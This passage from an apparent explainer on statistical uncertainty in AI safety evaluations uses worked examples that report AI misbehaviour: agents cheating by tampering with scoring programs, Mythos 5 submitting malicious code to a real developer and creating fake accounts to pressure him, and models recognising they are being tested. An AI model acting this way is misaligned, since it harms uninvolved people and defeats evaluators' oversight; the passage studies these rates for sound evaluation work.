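However, their seeds fixed the topic, and comparing conditions on the same seed removed most of the topic's effect. With 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for an average over all models, but only 1.14 to 1.47 for a paired difference between two conditions. In the earlier data with nine seeds, treating runs as independent made the standard error of an average about half what it should have been (0.056 instead of 0.105). For a paired difference, it made the standard error slightly too large (0.037 instead of 0.034).

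Sharma notes that pairing can also increase the variance of the difference between two agents' results, if those results are negatively correlated. This could happen if one agent does well on routine tasks but fails risky ones and the other does the opposite. The standard error calculated from the differences is still correct, but it is larger than it would have been with separate prompts for each agent.

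Evaluators can remove batch effects from a comparison of two agents by alternating between them within the same batch. If evaluators instead run the first agent on every prompt one day and the second agent the next day, both agents get the same prompts, but any change between the days still affects the result.

A biased judge also does less harm in a comparison, provided that its error rates are the same for both agents. The false alarms cancel, and

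reported difference = (1 − f − g) × true difference.

With the earlier values of 5 and 10 percent, the reported difference is 85 percent of the true one, so the better agent still scores higher on average. This no longer holds if the judge is more lenient towards one agent's writing style.

Faulty tasks can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' order (the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958). The original scores were therefore a much better guide to which agent was stronger than to how often any of them would succeed.

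## Judging a rate that someone else reports

Most people see an event rate as a single percentage in a news story, a leaderboard or a developer's safety report, without the log behind it. They can still work out roughly how uncertain it is by asking five questions, in this order:

1. What did the evaluator count as an event, and is the rate per step, per run or per scenario?
2. How many different prompts or scenarios did the runs cover?
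3. How many runs did each of them get?
4. What else did the runs share, such as a template, an environment, a judge or a launch date?
5. Is the claim about these prompts, about others like them, or about something wider?

The number of prompts is worth checking before the number of runs, because it limits how precise any claim about similar prompts can be, no matter how many times the evaluator ran each tested prompt.

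### Bracketing an interval without ρ

Published rates seldom come with ρ, but a reader can calculate the interval at both extremes. The calculation uses n independent runs for ρ = 0 and one observation for each of the k prompts for ρ = 1.

The standard error is at most √(p(1−p)/k), its value at ρ = 1. Each prompt's event rate lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of the rates can't exceed p(1−p). If the evaluator averages the prompts' rates, this limit holds even when some prompts have more runs than others.

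For the invented dataset, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 15 to 31 percent with n, which treats the hundred runs as independent, and 7 to 53 percent with k, which treats them as only ten observations. The Wilson interval calculated from the ten counts was 8 to 48 percent, close to the wider of these. If a conclusion holds throughout the wider interval, it doesn't depend on ρ. A conclusion that relies on the narrower interval needs evidence that ρ is small.

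This bracket applies to claims about prompts similar to those tested. If a claim covers only the prompts tested, and each prompt had the same number of runs, the interval for independent runs is already the widest.

### Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, 0.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists three other OpenAI models next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, 50.9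 and 62.8 percent.

It is easy to mistake what these percentages count. Gray Swan defines the benchmark score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes instead that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, which can't be right because 0.8 percent of 25 is a fifth of a scenario.

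The number of runs per scenario is less clear. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times but doesn't give the number of variants. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. The scores of 4.1, 50.9 and 62.8 percent are not multiples of 0.8, so either some scenarios have several variants or some runs are missing. If no runs are missing and all scenarios have the same number of variants, that number is at least six, which makes at least 30 runs per scenario and 750 in all.

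The tracker's front page gives each score as a percentage without an interval. The table below gives a narrow and a wide estimate of the uncertainty. The narrow estimate uses the assumed figure of 750 runs, and the wide one uses only the number of scenarios, 25. The table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 percent.

| Model | Cheating rate | 95% interval, 750 independent runs (assumed) | 95% interval, one observation per scenario |
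|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4–1.7% | 0–15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.9–5.8% | 1–20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.3–10.2% | 2–25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 47–54% | 33–69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 59–66% | 43–79% |

The gap between the first three models and the last two remains even with the widest margins of error. Even between Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, the difference is 47 points, with a standard error of 11. All the models were run on the same scenarios, so the standard error could be larger if the scenarios that raised one model's rate tended to lower the other's, but it would be at most 14.

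Scenarios in the same environment may also produce similar behaviour. If they agreed completely, the benchmark would have only about 11 independent observations. The standard error of the difference would then be about 16 points, and the difference would still be clear.

The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 has a standard error of 0.8 points if 750 runs are independent, but 4.3 points if each scenario counts once, so the gap could be due to chance. The same is true of the 12-point gap between the two worst models, which has a standard error of 2.5 or 14 points, respectively. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might still distinguish the models in each pair.

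For a claim about only these 25 scenarios, 750 runs would be enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Claude Fable 5.2. With 125 runs, the standard error of the gap between their cheating rates could be as large as 1.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

ρ for cheating determines where in the bracket the truth lies, but nobody has published it for this benchmark. If it were between 0.30 and 0.77, the range measured for success on GAIA, 750 runs would be as informative as 77 independent runs at the low end of that range and 32 at the high end. That is much closer to the wide end of the bracket, but it assumes that ρ for cheating is similar to ρ for success.

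### How one scenario can produce the whole rate

A score of 0.8 percent could come from a single scenario. Suppose an agent never cheats in 24 scenarios and cheats in a fifth of its runs in the other one. The average is 0.20/25 = 0.008. The squared deviations of the 25 rates from this average add up to 0.0384, so

standard error = √(0.0384/24) / √25 = 0.008.

When all the events come from one scenario, the standard error is as large as the overall rate, regardless of the rate in that scenario or the number of scenarios.

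Suppose instead that the six cheating runs, out of an assumed 750, came from six different scenarios. The score would still be 0.8 percent, but the standard error would be only 0.3 points. A developer could look for a specific flaw behind the first pattern, while this one suggests a weak general tendency. A reader can't tell from the published score which pattern occurred.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is also the lowest of 20. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below that model's true rate, because a model is more likely to score lowest if the scenarios happened to suit it.

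### Many replays of one incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a much more detailed set of counts. In July 2026, some agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge acted against real people on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

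The incident has several possible rates. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that there were 19 such actions and that the runs covered seven models and two simulated networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. The other models account for one in 79. The pooled 8 percent therefore depends on the mix of models tested. Because the runs covered only two networks, none of these rates gives a useful interval for other challenges.

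To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst run, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications and ran each of ten models 25 times with each number, for a total of 225 runs per model.

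With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs (Wilson interval 87 to 100 percent). When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 (4 to 30 percent). The binomial formula is appropriate here because the runs in each group start from the same text. The comparison is strong evidence that the added section changed the model's behaviour in this situation but didn't reliably stop the attack.

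The replays all continue one transcript, so they amount to a single observation about how Mythos 5 behaves in other situations. Another 2,500 replays would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what it does after a different start. The transcript was also unusual, chosen because an attack was already under way. The 25 out of 25 therefore estimates the probability that Mythos 5 continues the attack from that point, and it isn't comparable with the 9 out of 43, which counts runs from the beginning.

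Small changes to the setup can matter too. Most models often continued the attack even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm a real person. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

Of the replays across all ten models and nine versions of the summary, 42 percent continued the attack. This figure comes from thousands of runs, but it averages over models and edits that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often agents attack in other settings.

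### A hundred scenarios with a few runs each

Järviniemi and colleagues addressed the limits of a single transcript with a second test, in which eight models faced 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs per scenario. They counted a run if the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The intervals below are calculated from their rates:

| Model | Runs per scenario | Rate | 95% interval, independent runs | 95% interval, one observation per scenario |
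|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% | 56–64% | 50–69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% | 27–37% | 24–42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% | 5–10% | 3–14% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% | 0–1% | 0–4% |

The two readings differ much less here than on the tracker, because correlation can raise the variance at most fivefold with five runs per scenario, but up to thirtyfold with 30. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra remains even under the reading with the larger variance, so the missing ρ hardly matters.

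The choice of event affects the rate more for some models than for others. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8 percent of runs but created a fake identity in 27 percent. It also ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of 200 runs, so both rates might have been higher in longer tests.

One automated pipeline wrote all 100 scenarios, and one model, Opus 5, simulated the environment in every run. The intervals therefore apply only to other scenarios from the same pipeline. They also don't account for models noticing that they are being tested. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the newer models' lower rates.

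### What evaluators should publish

Few developers publish enough for even this kind of check. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur describes a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, including the Claude 2 card. Only one result in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. No result came with the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret it.

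Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm. Some of them, such as the loss ratio behind a decision threshold, help readers decide what to do about a result. Others, such as the effective sample size, follow from the raw counts. Someone who only wants to recalculate an interval needs four things:

- The definition of the event and the unit it applies to.
- The exact numbers of prompts, runs and events.
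- The number of runs and events on each prompt, under a label that stays the same for every agent.
- Anything else that groups the runs, such as a shared template, environment, seed or batch.

Kaur's template includes ρ, or an upper bound on it. This list instead includes counts for each prompt, which are more useful because a reader can calculate ρ from them, see whether one prompt produced most of the events, and compare two agents prompt by prompt. The counts are also easy to publish. For Gray Swan's benchmark, they would be 25 pairs of numbers per model, with anonymous labels such as "scenario 7, environment 3", so the scenarios could stay private and out of training data.

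Readers need transcripts, not just counts, to check whether the evaluator classified the runs correctly. NIST notes that the public logs of SWE-bench let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole after someone discovered it. If an evaluator needs to keep a test set secret, NIST suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks.

### Deployment logs

Counts for each user are harder to publish than counts for each prompt. Replacing names with numbers doesn't protect a customer who made 3,000 of 10,000 runs, since anyone who knows roughly how much that customer uses the service could find their row and see how many violations they had. The problem is worse for rare events, because one user may account for all of them.

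Grouping users into bands, such as "1 to 10 runs" and "11 to 100 runs", hides individuals but also some of the variation between them. It is safer for the operator to publish the number of users, runs and events, the standard error clustered by user, and n²/Σm², which measures how unevenly the runs are divided among users. These figures are easy to calculate while the operator still has the users' identities, but may be impossible to calculate after it deletes them.

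Even totals can reveal how violations were distributed across users. If one user with a small share of the runs caused every violation, the clustered standard error will be about as large as the rate, as with the single scenario above. Readers could then infer that the violations were probably concentrated in very few accounts, but not whose they were. That disclosure seems acceptable in exchange for an interval that accounts for clustering when the log is large, but perhaps not when it covers only a handful of customers.

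The larger drawback is that outsiders can't check the totals or regroup the runs, for example by organisation instead of user. An independent auditor with confidential access could do both, but this would take time and legal agreements. An operator who can't arrange an audit could at least publish the largest share of runs by any one user, which is enough to do the worst-case calculation for logs without user labels.
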